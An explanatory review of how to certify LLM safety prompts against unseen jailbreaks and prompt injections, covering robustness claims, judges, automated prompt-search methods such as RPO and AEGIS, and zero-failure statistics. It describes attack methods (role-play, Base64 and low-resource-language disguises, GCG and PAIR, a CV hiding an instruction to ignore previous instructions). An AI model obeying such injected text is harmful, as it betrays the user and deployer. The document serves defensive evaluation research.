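# Certifying the robustness of LLM safety prompts against unseen attacks

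## Safety prompts, attacks and three kinds of robustness claim

A safety prompt is text that a deployer adds to a language model's input to make the model behave more safely, without changing its weights (the numbers set by training). The deployer is whoever builds a product on the model, such as a bank with a customer chatbot or a company whose software agent reads email. The prompt may tell the model to refuse requests for dangerous help, or to ignore instructions that appear inside documents. Safety prompts are cheap, and anyone can write one. A deployer can also search for one automatically, with one model proposing wordings and another attacking them until no attack succeeds. The final wording has resisted every attack tried on it, but what that implies about untried attacks depends on which of three robustness claims is being made, and these are easy to confuse.

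### Where the prompt sits, and why it does not bind the model

Most safety prompts go into the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the input where the deployer describes the application. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant. *IHDec* (2026) represents the full input as the system prompt followed by the conversation so far, the user's current message and any documents the application has retrieved. A deployer can also add a safety prompt to each user message as a prefix or suffix. Either way, the model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next.

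A system prompt influences a model because model developers train for it. OpenAI's public rules for its models include a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within what remains. This training makes a model likely to obey the system prompt but does not guarantee it. A model can still give too much weight to a lower-priority user request (*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, 2026). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases, where a programmer can pass user input as a parameter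 that the engine cannot execute as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation between instructions and data.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-priority instruction conflicted with a higher-priority one. Overall compliance with the higher-priority instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across configurations. Stricter wording in the system prompt helped some models, but the benefit depended on the model and on how the conflicting text arrived.

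There is also a question of what kind of influence a safety prompt has. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, took the question to signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, FA the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and the response criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], with a lower c meaning a readier refusal. Across 13 models, system prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.302, against 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering, and the shift went the same way in every model. The effect on d′ was much smaller and less consistent. (Most of the weight rests on ten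 open-weight models, since the three proprietary ones saw only 28 to 30 requests each.)

A safety prompt that stops more attacks may do so only because it makes the model refuse more requests of all kinds. A prompt that made the model refuse every request would pass any test made up only of attacks. A robustness result therefore needs to come with the model's refusal rate on harmless requests.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

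In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that the developer or deployer has forbidden. McCauley and colleagues use a harmless toy version, in which the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". A model that uses the word in its reply breaks the rule, even though the user never mentioned or disputed it. In real jailbreaks, the forbidden output might be instructions for a weapon.

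In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate, who has no access to the system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses "direct" when the user types the overriding instructions. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

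Jailbreaks and injections require different things of a safety prompt. To resist a jailbreak, the model has to recognise a harmful request. The hidden line in the CV asks for nothing harmful in itself, and would be a legitimate instruction if the recruiter had written it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states formally that no message is inherently an instruction or data, and that its status depends on the context. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed the higher-priority instruction 84.6% of the time on average when the conflicting instruction came from the user, and 69.6% when it came through a tool's output. Models that did well on one did not always do well on the other, so good results against jailbreaks are poor evidence of robustness to injections.

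### Threat model, judge and attack success rate

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change, what resources they have, and what counts as success. NIST grades attackers' knowledge from white-box (full knowledge of the system, including the weights) to black-box (almost none), and lists the things an attacker may control: queries, documents that the model will read, training data, or the model itself. A safety prompt can't protect against an attacker who controls the model, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can delete the prompt. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives a complete example of a threat model for image classifiers. The attacker knows the architecture, parameters, gradients and defence, but can alter an image only by a perturbation of size at most ε and can't change the training data or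 the trained weights.

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces. Researchers on image classifiers came to insist on testing defences with such attacks after many defences that had looked successful failed against attackers who knew how they worked. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) describes this history as a cat-and-mouse game.

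The judge is the model, rule or person that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The choice of judge can affect the measured result more than any other factor. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. A judge that treated any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. With a judge model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, the count fell to four, or 2.7%. The researchers read one set of 50 final responses from the model Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

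Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accordingly keep the judge apart from the success criterion that it stands in for. If α is the true probability that an attack succeeds, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of non-successes that it wrongly flags. A judge that misses half of all real failures, and raises no false alarms, halves the apparent risk.

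The attack success rate (ASR) can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published ASRs usually count requests (the attacker's goals), and treat a request as broken if any attempt on it worked. Making more attempts then raises the rate even if the attack itself is no better. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 1%, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts.

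### Three claims and what would refute them

Fail(a) is 1 if the model's response to the attack input a, with the safety prompt in place, meets the failure criterion, and 0 otherwise. Someone who calls a prompt robust may mean any of the following.

- **Record claim.** These tested attacks failed: Fail(a) = 0 for each of a₁, …, aₙ.
- **Rate claim.** An attack drawn at random from a distribution D succeeds with probability at most p.
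- **Universal claim.** No attack in a set S succeeds: Fail(a) = 0 for every a in S.

The record claim is about the past, so it stays true even if a new attack works tomorrow. A critic can refute it only by finding a mistake in the record, such as a transcript in which the model gave harmful help and the judge missed it.

The rate claim is about a population of attacks, most of which nobody has run. For any p above zero it allows some failures, so one successful attack does not refute it. Jung and Szyller make the same point about reported robustness scores for image classifiers, which already allow for individual failures. Too many failures among fresh draws from D would count against a rate claim. If p = 1% and the true failure rate is at that limit, 500 independent draws would produce five failures on average, so a single failure is consistent with the claim. Fifteen or more would occur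 in only about two of every ten thousand such tests, and most people would then reject the claim. Successful attacks from outside D have no bearing on it, though they may be alarming for other reasons.

A single counterexample inside S refutes the universal claim, however rare or contrived it is and however long it took to find. The certified guarantees for image classifiers that Jung and Szyller discuss have this form, and are false if any perturbation within the certified size changes the prediction. A true universal claim implies a rate claim with p = 0 for every distribution that draws only from S, but a rate claim for one such distribution does not imply the universal claim, even if p = 0.

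### A prompt that survived 500 attempts

Suppose a deployer takes 100 harmful requests and applies five attack methods to each: a role-play script, Base64 encoding (which turns the text into an unreadable-looking string), translation into Zulu, and two more. The deployer sends each of the 500 results to the model once, and the judge finds no failures.

The deployer can already make the record claim, provided they write down the model version, the exact prompt, the sampling settings and the judge. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0 out of 500 attempts, or 0 out of 100 requests.

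A rate claim has several further requirements. The deployer has to specify D and show that the attacks are a random sample from it, which a hand-picked set of five methods is not. The draws have to be independent, which five disguises of one request are not. The prompt has to be frozen before the test, because editing it until these attacks fail guarantees a clean result. The claim also needs a confidence level. If 500 attempts met all these conditions and none succeeded, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. If the judge catches only 80% of real failures, that figure becomes 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75%.

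Even a sound rate claim does not rule out a large number of failures. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a service that received a million attempts from D could see 6,000 failures. The claim can also be true while an adaptive attacker, who does not draw from D, looks for one input that works and then sends it every time.

More testing usually can't establish the universal claim. Let S be the set of inputs that consist of one of the 100 requests followed by any 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each request has about 10^90 possible endings, so the deployer needs an argument that covers all of them at once. Formal certificates supply one for some carefully chosen sets. Testing alone is enough only when S is small enough to test every input. If S is just the 500 tested inputs and the model always gives the same response to the same input, the record claim and the universal claim are equivalent,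 but the universal claim then covers no attack that the deployer has not already run.

Most deployed models sample their output at random, so they can respond differently to the same input. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without any jailbreak. The stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests, though some outputs were incoherent or off topic. A universal claim about a sampling model must therefore cover every response the sampler could produce, or the sampling must be fixed so that only one response is possible. Observing one refusal per input doesn't show that the model would always refuse that input.

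### Three grades of "unseen"

An unseen attack is one that the deployer did not use to find the safety prompt or to test it. Unseen attacks can be new to very different degrees, and it is useful to distinguish three grades.

A **new request** uses a known attack method, as when an attacker wraps the same role-play script around a 101st harmful request. A **new method** belongs to a known family, as when the deployer tested Base64 and an attacker uses Morse code. NIST classes both encodings among attacks that disguise a request so that the model still understands it but its safety training no longer applies. A **new family** works on a different principle. Relative to the five methods above, it could be a string of apparent nonsense that an optimisation algorithm has tuned to elicit compliance, or a conversation that starts with innocent questions and escalates over many turns.

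The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of convention. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts role-play in the same family, template attacks, as a method that encrypts the request. NIST places role-play and ciphers in separate families. If a deployer has tested only role-play, an encrypted request is therefore a new method within a tested family under the first scheme, but a new family under NIST's. It seems best to choose the scheme before testing starts, because afterwards it will be tempting to call every surprise a new family.

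The grade determines how much evidence 500 attempts provide. For new requests, the deployer has a sample of 100 and can draw more from the same pool. For new methods, the sample is the five methods the deployer tried, which were not drawn at random. For new families, the sample is perhaps two, from a population that no one can list, so a rate claim needs an assumption about how future attacks will resemble past ones. Chen and Liu warn that performance against known attacks may be a poor indicator of performance against advanced and unseen ones, and this warning applies most strongly to new families. A universal claim does not depend on families. A valid proof covers every input in S, including any produced by an attack invented next year, but no input outside S.

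## Searching for a safety prompt with a second model as attacker

A deployer who searches for a safety prompt automatically usually wants the wording that does best against its own worst attack. This is a minimax problem. Let s(p, a) be the probability that attack a succeeds when prompt p is in place. The deployer looks for the prompt that attains

min over p in P of [ max over a in S of s(p, a) ],

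where P is the set of prompts the deployer is willing to use and S is the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Suppose S contains only three attacks. Against one prompt they succeed 0%, 0% and 12% of the time, and against another they succeed 6% of the time each. The first prompt has the better average (4% against 6%), but a minimax search picks the second, because an attacker facing the first prompt would simply use the 12% attack every time. In practice P should contain only prompts that keep refusals of harmless requests acceptably low.

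If the deployer could compute the inner maximum exactly, and it came to zero, the result would be a universal claim about S. For a language model and a realistic S, nobody knows how to do this. A search replaces the maximum with the strongest attack that one attacker finds on one budget. If T is the set of attacks actually tried, then

max over a in T of s(p, a) ≤ max over a in S of s(p, a).

The search therefore minimises a lower bound on the quantity the deployer cares about. A prompt can reduce that bound by making the model safer or just by being hard for this particular attacker to beat, and the measured number looks the same either way.

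### The loop

Most searches approximate the minimax problem with a loop:

1. The proposer writes a candidate prompt or edits the current one.
2. The attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail with that candidate in place.
3. The judge decides which responses count as failures.
4. The proposer receives the successful attacks, or a summary of them, and revises the prompt.
5. The loop stops when the attacker finds nothing, when the scores no longer improve, or when the budget runs out.

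Only the first of the three stopping conditions depends on the attacker failing, and it only covers failure within a budget the deployer chose. If the deployer doubles that budget, a prompt that seemed finished may need more work.

### Robust Prompt Optimization

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) presented an early version of this loop for jailbreaks, known as RPO. The safety prompt is a 20-token suffix that the deployer adds after the user's message. RPO finds the suffix with gradients, so the search needs a model whose weights are available. Zhou and colleagues used Llama-2-7B.

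The success rate of an attack moves in jumps and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. RPO works with two smoother quantities instead:

- L_adv = −log p(harmful response | attacked request)
- L_safe = −log p(refusal | attacked request)

The safe loss, L_safe, is 0.69 when the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. The attacker searches for the jailbreak with the lowest L_adv, and the proposer then edits the suffix to lower L_safe on that jailbreak.

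The training material consisted of 25 harmful instructions from AdvBench and three attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) tunes a string of seemingly meaningless text until the model complies. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's replies. JBC is a set of jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and shared on the website Jailbreak Chat.

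RPO selects attacks every 50 steps, or about ten times over its 500 steps. For each instruction, it generates a new GCG string and a new PAIR prompt with the current suffix in place, leaves the handwritten jailbreaks unchanged, and keeps the attack with the lowest L_adv. Between selections, it trains the suffix against these fixed attacks.

RPO replaces a token in the suffix at every step. Text can't change by a small amount, so RPO uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the safe loss most at each position. It shortlists the top 256 for each position, draws a random batch of 64 replacements from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each, and keeps the best one. The search takes a few hours. The resulting suffix is not meaningful English, so nobody can tell what it forbids by reading it.

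Zhou and colleagues tested the suffix on two benchmarks, JailbreakBench (100 harmful requests) and HarmBench (400). The HarmBench test included four attacks that the search had not used. One was TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which resembles PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded, without and then with the suffix.

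| Model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | PAIR on HarmBench | TAP on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 37.6% → 35.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 38.9% → 33.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 53.6% → 37.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.1% → 7.8% |

On GPT-4, the suffix prevented most of the successful attacks by PAIR, which was used in training, but almost none by TAP, which was unseen. On this evidence, the change of benchmark weakened the suffix more than the change of attack did. Once the requests came from HarmBench, PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 also barely fell, by 2.6 points against 1.8 for TAP (middle column). HarmBench contains kinds of request that the 25 training instructions did not cover, such as copyright infringement, and each benchmark has its own judge and attack settings. GCG was an exception, since its success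 rate on GPT-4 still fell from 22.3% to 9.0% on HarmBench.

The JailbreakBench results cover new requests, one of the three grades of "unseen". TAP is a new method, but it belongs to the same family as PAIR, which was already part of the search. Few-Shot, which fills the input with examples of a model complying, comes closest to a new family, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 9.3% to 7.0%. The paper also gives a theorem about unknown attackers, with a bound that depends on how often the new attacker is stronger than the old one.

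Some of the training attacks still worked after RPO had optimised its suffix. The handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 70% of requests to Vicuna, down from 79%. RPO stopped because it had completed 500 steps, even though the suffix had not withstood every attack. When Zhou and colleagues let PAIR and GCG optimise against the finished suffix, success on Vicuna rose only slightly, from 16% to 20% for PAIR and from 0% to 1% for GCG. But the suffix had been trained against those same two methods, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later tested stronger adaptive attacks on defences of this kind.

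RPO's effect on harmless use is less clear. In the original tests, conversational quality on Vicuna fell modestly (from 6.57 to 5.96 on a benchmark called MT-Bench), with almost no loss of general knowledge. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested RPO again in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, using 500 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as one from a student who has "bombed" a test and wants to apologise to a professor. Vicuna answered 90.9% of these without a defence and 11.8% with RPO. RPO also cut the average success rate of nine types of attack prompt from 35.4% to 3.0%, but a model that refuses nearly nine in ten borderline requests would probably stop most attacks anyway. On another model, Openchat, RPO did not reduce the attack success rate, which was 71.2% without it and 71.4% with it. The different test questions seem unlikely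 to fully explain the gap between the two teams' results for Vicuna. The teams may also have used different suffixes.

### Language models on both sides

A deployer who can reach a model only through an API has no access to its gradients. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients with written feedback, so that language models write both the attacks and the defence. The test case is a grading assistant at National Taiwan University. A student hides text in an essay to get full marks, and the safety prompt tells the model to detect such text. The hidden text is a prompt injection because the student is a third party to the exchange between the teacher and the model.

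The attacker first improves its injections for a fixed number of rounds against the current best defence. Then the defence prompt evolves against the best of those injections. The two phases alternate until neither side improves or they reach a maximum number of cycles, which was eight in the main experiment.

Within a turn, the system collects the cases in which a prompt did badly and asks a language model what is wrong with it. Liu and colleagues call the answers "textual gradients". A second request asks the model to rewrite the prompt accordingly, and the system scores the new candidates and keeps the best. An attack earns half its score for avoiding detection and half for raising the mark, measured as

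(attacked mark − honest mark) / (maximum mark − honest mark).

On a ten-point scale, raising an essay's score from 8 to 9 therefore counts for 0.5, and raising it from 1 to 2 only 0.11. Half of a defence's score comes from detecting attacks and half from leaving honest essays alone.

The search used 50 benign essays written by GPT. Liu and colleagues then tested the defence on 143 real student essays containing injections and 100 without. Detection rose from 8% at the start to 75% after two cycles and 84% after eight, while the share of honest essays correctly passed fell from 99% to 89%. A human-written prompt for the same task detected 64% of injections and passed 91% of honest essays. After eight cycles, the searched prompt still missed about 23 of the 143 attacks and wrongly flagged about 11 of the 100 honest essays.

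Part of this gain comes from the model being readier to report an injection, because the final prompt tells it to do so whenever there is any ambiguity. The signal-detection formulas that Gupta and Tanwisuth applied to system prompts can separate this readiness from the ability to tell attacks from essays. The response criterion c fell from about 1.9 to 0.1, which means the model became much readier to report an injection. Discriminability d′ also rose, from about 0.9 to 2.2, compared with 1.7 for the human-written prompt. The starting value is rough because it rests on a single false alarm. AEGIS seems to have found a prompt that improves the model's ability to tell attacks from essays as well as making it more suspicious.

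The student essays give a fairer test than most, because the attacker in the loop did not write them. They are new instances and probably include some new methods, but Liu and colleagues did not sort them by method, so we can't tell how many. The goal and setting also stayed the same throughout, and none of the attacks was adaptive, because the students had written their injections for an earlier grader. Liu and colleagues measured their own attacker against the human-written prompt, where it ended with a 100% success rate, but that result doesn't show whether it could still beat the final defence.

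The result also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues developed the prompt on GPT-4.1-mini. With the same prompt, Gemini-2.5-flash detected 98% of the attacks and GPT-4.1-nano detected 15%.

### Searching for code as well as words

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to the software around the model. It protects agents, meaning models that act through tools such as file systems and payment services. The search produces written policies and a program that can block an action whatever the model decides. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that policies alone leave safety dependent on the model's compliance.

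A model called the Designer drafts the policies and code. A second model, the Criticizer, reviews the draft without seeing any of the test tasks and looks for rules that an attacker could evade with an easy change, such as renaming a file or rephrasing an instruction. Drafts that pass this review are run on increasingly large sets of tests, with results for attacks and ordinary tasks measured separately. An Analyzer then sorts the failures into patterns to inform the next draft. The attacks in this loop come from a fixed benchmark and do not adapt to each draft, so the search only approximates the inner maximum over attacks, using a fixed list of them.

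Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each of fifteen combinations of five models and three domains, and tested each result on 70 held-out attacks. EvoSafeHarness reduced the number of successful attacks from 479 without a defence to 105, out of 1,050. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. One combination, DeepSeek V4-Flash working with files, accounted for 31 of the 105 successful attacks, which comprised 26 of 35 direct harmful requests and 5 of 35 injections.

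These held-out attacks are mostly new requests of known kinds. In a harder test, Li and colleagues took harnesses developed on the AgentDojo benchmark and ran them unchanged on AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and longer tasks. No attack succeeded, compared with 12.8% without a defence, and the agents still completed 75.0% of their tasks. However, the attacks used the same general method as before, planting instructions in content that the agent reads. The team also tested one model on a third benchmark against an adaptive attacker, which revised each injection after seeing how the agent had responded. Within 16 attempts per task, the attacker raised the share of successful attacks from 10.7% to 17.9%.

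None of this can be credited to a safety prompt alone. In one deployment, the search deleted a general written safety policy because the other checks already stopped every attack the policy stopped, and the policy lowered performance on ordinary tasks by ten points.

### A new prompt for every input

So far, the deployer has fixed one prompt and the attacker has responded to it. Some defences reverse this order by writing a prompt after the input arrives. In *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a classifier first separates safe requests from suspicious ones. For a suspicious request, a small guard model writes a prompt that summarises the task, lists the risky elements and gives instructions for responding. The target model receives this prompt instead of the original text. Another model scores the response from 1 to 10, and if the score is low, the guard tries again with its recent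 failures included as context.

The best-known results from EvoDefense are for AutoDAN-turbo, an attack that discovers its own jailbreak strategies. Its success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini-3-flash and from 43.4% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained the guard on AutoDAN-turbo and one other attack, so these results cover new requests and new target models but not a new attack. Three other attacks (AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP) were new to the guard. On Qwen-7B, each of the five attacks succeeded on at most 8.1% of requests, down from between 39.7% and 59.1%. In these tests the researchers generated the attacks against undefended models and then replayed them against defended ones, so no attacker could adapt to the guard.

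Obidov and colleagues apply the idea to the model's internal representations instead of text. A small neural network takes the representation of the input at an intermediate layer and turns it into a single vector, which the defence inserts back into the computation at the same layer. This is not strictly a safety prompt, since it contains no words and requires access to the model's internals. The researchers trained the network on a fixed set that included 50 examples of GCG and handwritten jailbreaks, rather than against an attacker.

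Across five models, between 0.4% and 1.4% of attack prompts succeeded, and the models answered at least 93% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. With one fixed vector trained on the same data, 47.2% of attacks succeeded on Vicuna and 79.3% on Openchat, so most of the improvement came from adapting the vector to the input. Seven of the nine attack types were absent from training. Of those seven, one was the plain harmful request and five were other methods that optimise token strings, as GCG does. The seventh, PAIR, is the best candidate for a new family of attack, and its success rate on Openchat fell from 97.1% to 4.4%. None of the nine was designed to fool the network that generates the vectors.

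That omission matters because composing the prompt late doesn't give the deployer the last move. The deployer has committed to a rule g for producing prompts, and the attacker can search for inputs that make the rule produce a bad one. The problem becomes

min over g of [ max over a in S of s(g(a), a) ],

which has the same form as before, with a larger space of defences to choose from.

### What a verifier adds

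Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which dates from 2006, uses a very similar loop to write programs. A learner proposes a program, and a verifier checks it against a formal specification. If the program violates the specification, the verifier returns a counterexample, a specific case in which the program fails. The learner adds this case to its list and proposes another program. If there is no counterexample, the verifier proves this and the loop ends.

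*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the learner, to plan how to restack toy blocks, and a logical solver as the verifier. In one case, GPT-4's plan had the gripper pick up block 2 from the table when block 2 was on top of block 3. The solver found that the first five steps already made the plan impossible, and the feedback ruled out every plan that began with them. The solver verified that GPT-4's next plan was correct.

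*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to a more practical kind of policy, rules about who may access which data. A reviewer first approves a formal description of what the policy must allow and forbid. A language model then drafts the policy, and a symbolic tool checks it against the description for every possible request. In an illustration about a music-sharing app, the researchers deleted one rule from a correct policy. The tool found a case in which the album's producer downloads a track that is still under embargo. On a benchmark of 221 tasks, the system found a policy that passed every check each time, in fewer than three attempts on average. It returns no policy if 20 attempts aren't enough.

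A verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, but an attacker can only find counterexamples. A successful attack is a real counterexample, provided the judge is right. When the attacker finds nothing, the loop ends with an unbroken candidate, as it would with a verifier, but without proof that the candidate can't be broken.

A safety-prompt search also lacks a formal specification. AutoCedar can define precisely which requests a policy must deny, but no one has a formal definition of harmful help, so a safety-prompt search relies on a judge. Even when a precise definition is possible, people can make mistakes writing it down. Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar's policies with 200 reference policies and found that 178 were equivalent. In 19 of the other 22 cases, the policy had passed every check, but the target it was checked against was wrong or left too much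 open.

### Old failures that return

A synthesis loop with a finite number of candidates must end if the learner never proposes a candidate that an earlier counterexample rules out. Each counterexample eliminates at least the candidate that produced it, so the learner eventually reaches a correct program or runs out of candidates. This guarantee is lost when a language model proposes the candidates, because earlier failures are only text in its input and it can still propose a draft that they rule out.

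A new draft of the prompt can repeat an old mistake. A verifier would catch this at the next check, so the search would only take longer, but an attacker can miss it and leave the final prompt unsafe. Suppose prompt 1 fails against a role-play attack. Prompt 2 fixes that but fails against Base64, and prompt 3 fixes the Base64 failure by dropping the sentence that had stopped the role-play attack. If the attacker now tries only encodings, it finds nothing, and the loop stops at a prompt that the first attack would break.

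Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how often automatic prompt edits undo earlier successes on ordinary benchmarks. On one set of 393 multiple-choice questions, the optimised prompts produced eight more correct answers than the originals, with 31 answers changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The pattern varied a good deal, and on a privacy task with a newer model, ten answers improved and none got worse. These tests had no attacker, so they show that edits can undo earlier successes but not how often this happens with safety prompts.

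Better models may reduce the problem. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to revise a text until it met requirements such as an exact word count, with a complete and correct list of errors after each attempt. Failed runs often returned to a rejected text word for word. The models' average success rates ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both averaged at least 99%. A strong proposer can evidently act on exact feedback when the requirements are this clear. A list of successful jailbreaks is less helpful because the proposer has to work out the general rule from examples.

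### Replaying attacks and checking harmless requests

The obvious remedy is to keep every successful attack and accept a new draft only if it withstands all of them. In the example above, rerunning the role-play attack would have shown immediately that prompt 3 fails. AutoCedar does the equivalent by repeating all its checks on every attempt. AEGIS stores past feedback but trains each new defence against only the current best attack. The stored feedback helps, since removing it lowered detection by about 5%, but it doesn't ensure that older attacks still fail.

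Keeping the attacks themselves is better than keeping a running summary of lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model solved 18 of 19 problems in a regression test after condensing all its cases into notes together, but only 10 when it updated the notes bit by bit. An automatic prompt optimiser, used to repair the damage, produced a prompt that included a warning against relying on the notes. Summaries can still help a proposer to see patterns, and *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) keeps earlier failure reports for this purpose. But the decision to accept a draft should rest on rerunning the attacks.

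Replaying can miss even known attacks, because most models sample their responses. If an attack still works on 5% of attempts, a single replay misses it 95% of the time and ten replays miss it 60% of the time. An optimised string is also specific to the prompt it was built against, so a small change to the prompt's wording may defeat the string even though a new one would be just as easy to find. RPO therefore regenerates its GCG and PAIR attacks instead of storing them.

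The search can also fail in the opposite way, by selecting a prompt that refuses too much. AEGIS and EvoSafeHarness both guard against this by including a check on harmless requests in the score. The two evaluations of RPO on Vicuna suggest that the check's usefulness depends on which requests it contains, and borderline requests are probably the most informative.

Both remedies also turn their test cases into training material. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to select them, but 5.2 on questions held back until the end. EvoSafeHarness reports a larger drop. Without the Criticizer, its search produced harnesses that did at least as well on the search tasks but scored 19.5 points lower on held-out ones, where the score is the share of ordinary tasks completed minus the attack success rate. An audit found that these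 harnesses had more than twice as many rules tied to literal names in the benchmark. A claim about a rate therefore has to come from testing a frozen prompt on fresh cases.

An archive contains only the attacks that the attacker in the loop has found, and a different attacker may find others. *DARWIN* (2026) tested a new evolving attacker on released defenders from systems that train the defender's weights instead of searching for a prompt. Two of these systems, LSA and MAGIC, had trained their defenders in competition with their own attackers. The new attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every released defender.

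## What it shows when testing finds no failures

Suppose a deployer freezes a safety prompt, then tests it on freshly drawn attacks and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a prompt that rarely fails will often pass a short test. But the result can put an upper limit on that rate. The limit depends on the number of tests and on five assumptions, most of which a search loop violates.

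### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single attack succeeds. Each attack then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 1%, a run of 100 tests comes out clean 37% of the time, a run of 200 tests 13% of the time, and a run of 299 tests just under 5% of the time. By the usual convention, a deployer can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. So 299 clean tests rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. For any n, the upper limit is the p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05:

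p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520, the number of prompts in AdvBench, this gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 attempts.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p_max ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a reminder to surgeons in the BMJ, applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series had reported a major vascular injury in which a patient lost a limb or died, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The 3 changes with the confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out in a clinical setting. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6, and 520 tests without a failure give an upper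 limit of 0.88%.

More familiar methods don't work when testing finds no failures. The textbook margin of error is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate, so it is zero when that rate is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that such approximations cannot be applied when no events occur. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, which in this case are all zeros. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that work by repeated sampling, notes that the bootstrap gave an interval from 0 to 0 for a case with no successful attacks, where the exact upper limit was 3.6%.

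The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate p, not an estimate of it. Regulators have drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* observes that this can make some of those side effects look more frequent than they are. 95% confidence means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time, not that p has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Assigning probabilities to values of p requires a prior, a distribution of beliefs about p before the test. After 520 clean tests, a uniform prior puts the 95% limit at 0.57%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when no prior information is assumed, puts it at 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) cites such conflicts as a reason to build real information into the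 prior instead.

### What the search loop does to the assumptions

| What the bound assumes | What happens in a search loop |
|---|---|
| The tests are independent. | The attacker produces many variants of one idea and bases later attempts on earlier replies. |
| The deployer fixes n in advance. | The loop stops when a batch comes out clean. |
| The prompt stays the same. | The proposer edits it after every batch with a failure. |
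| The attacks come from a stated source. | The attacker adjusts to each new prompt, so the attacks follow no single distribution. |
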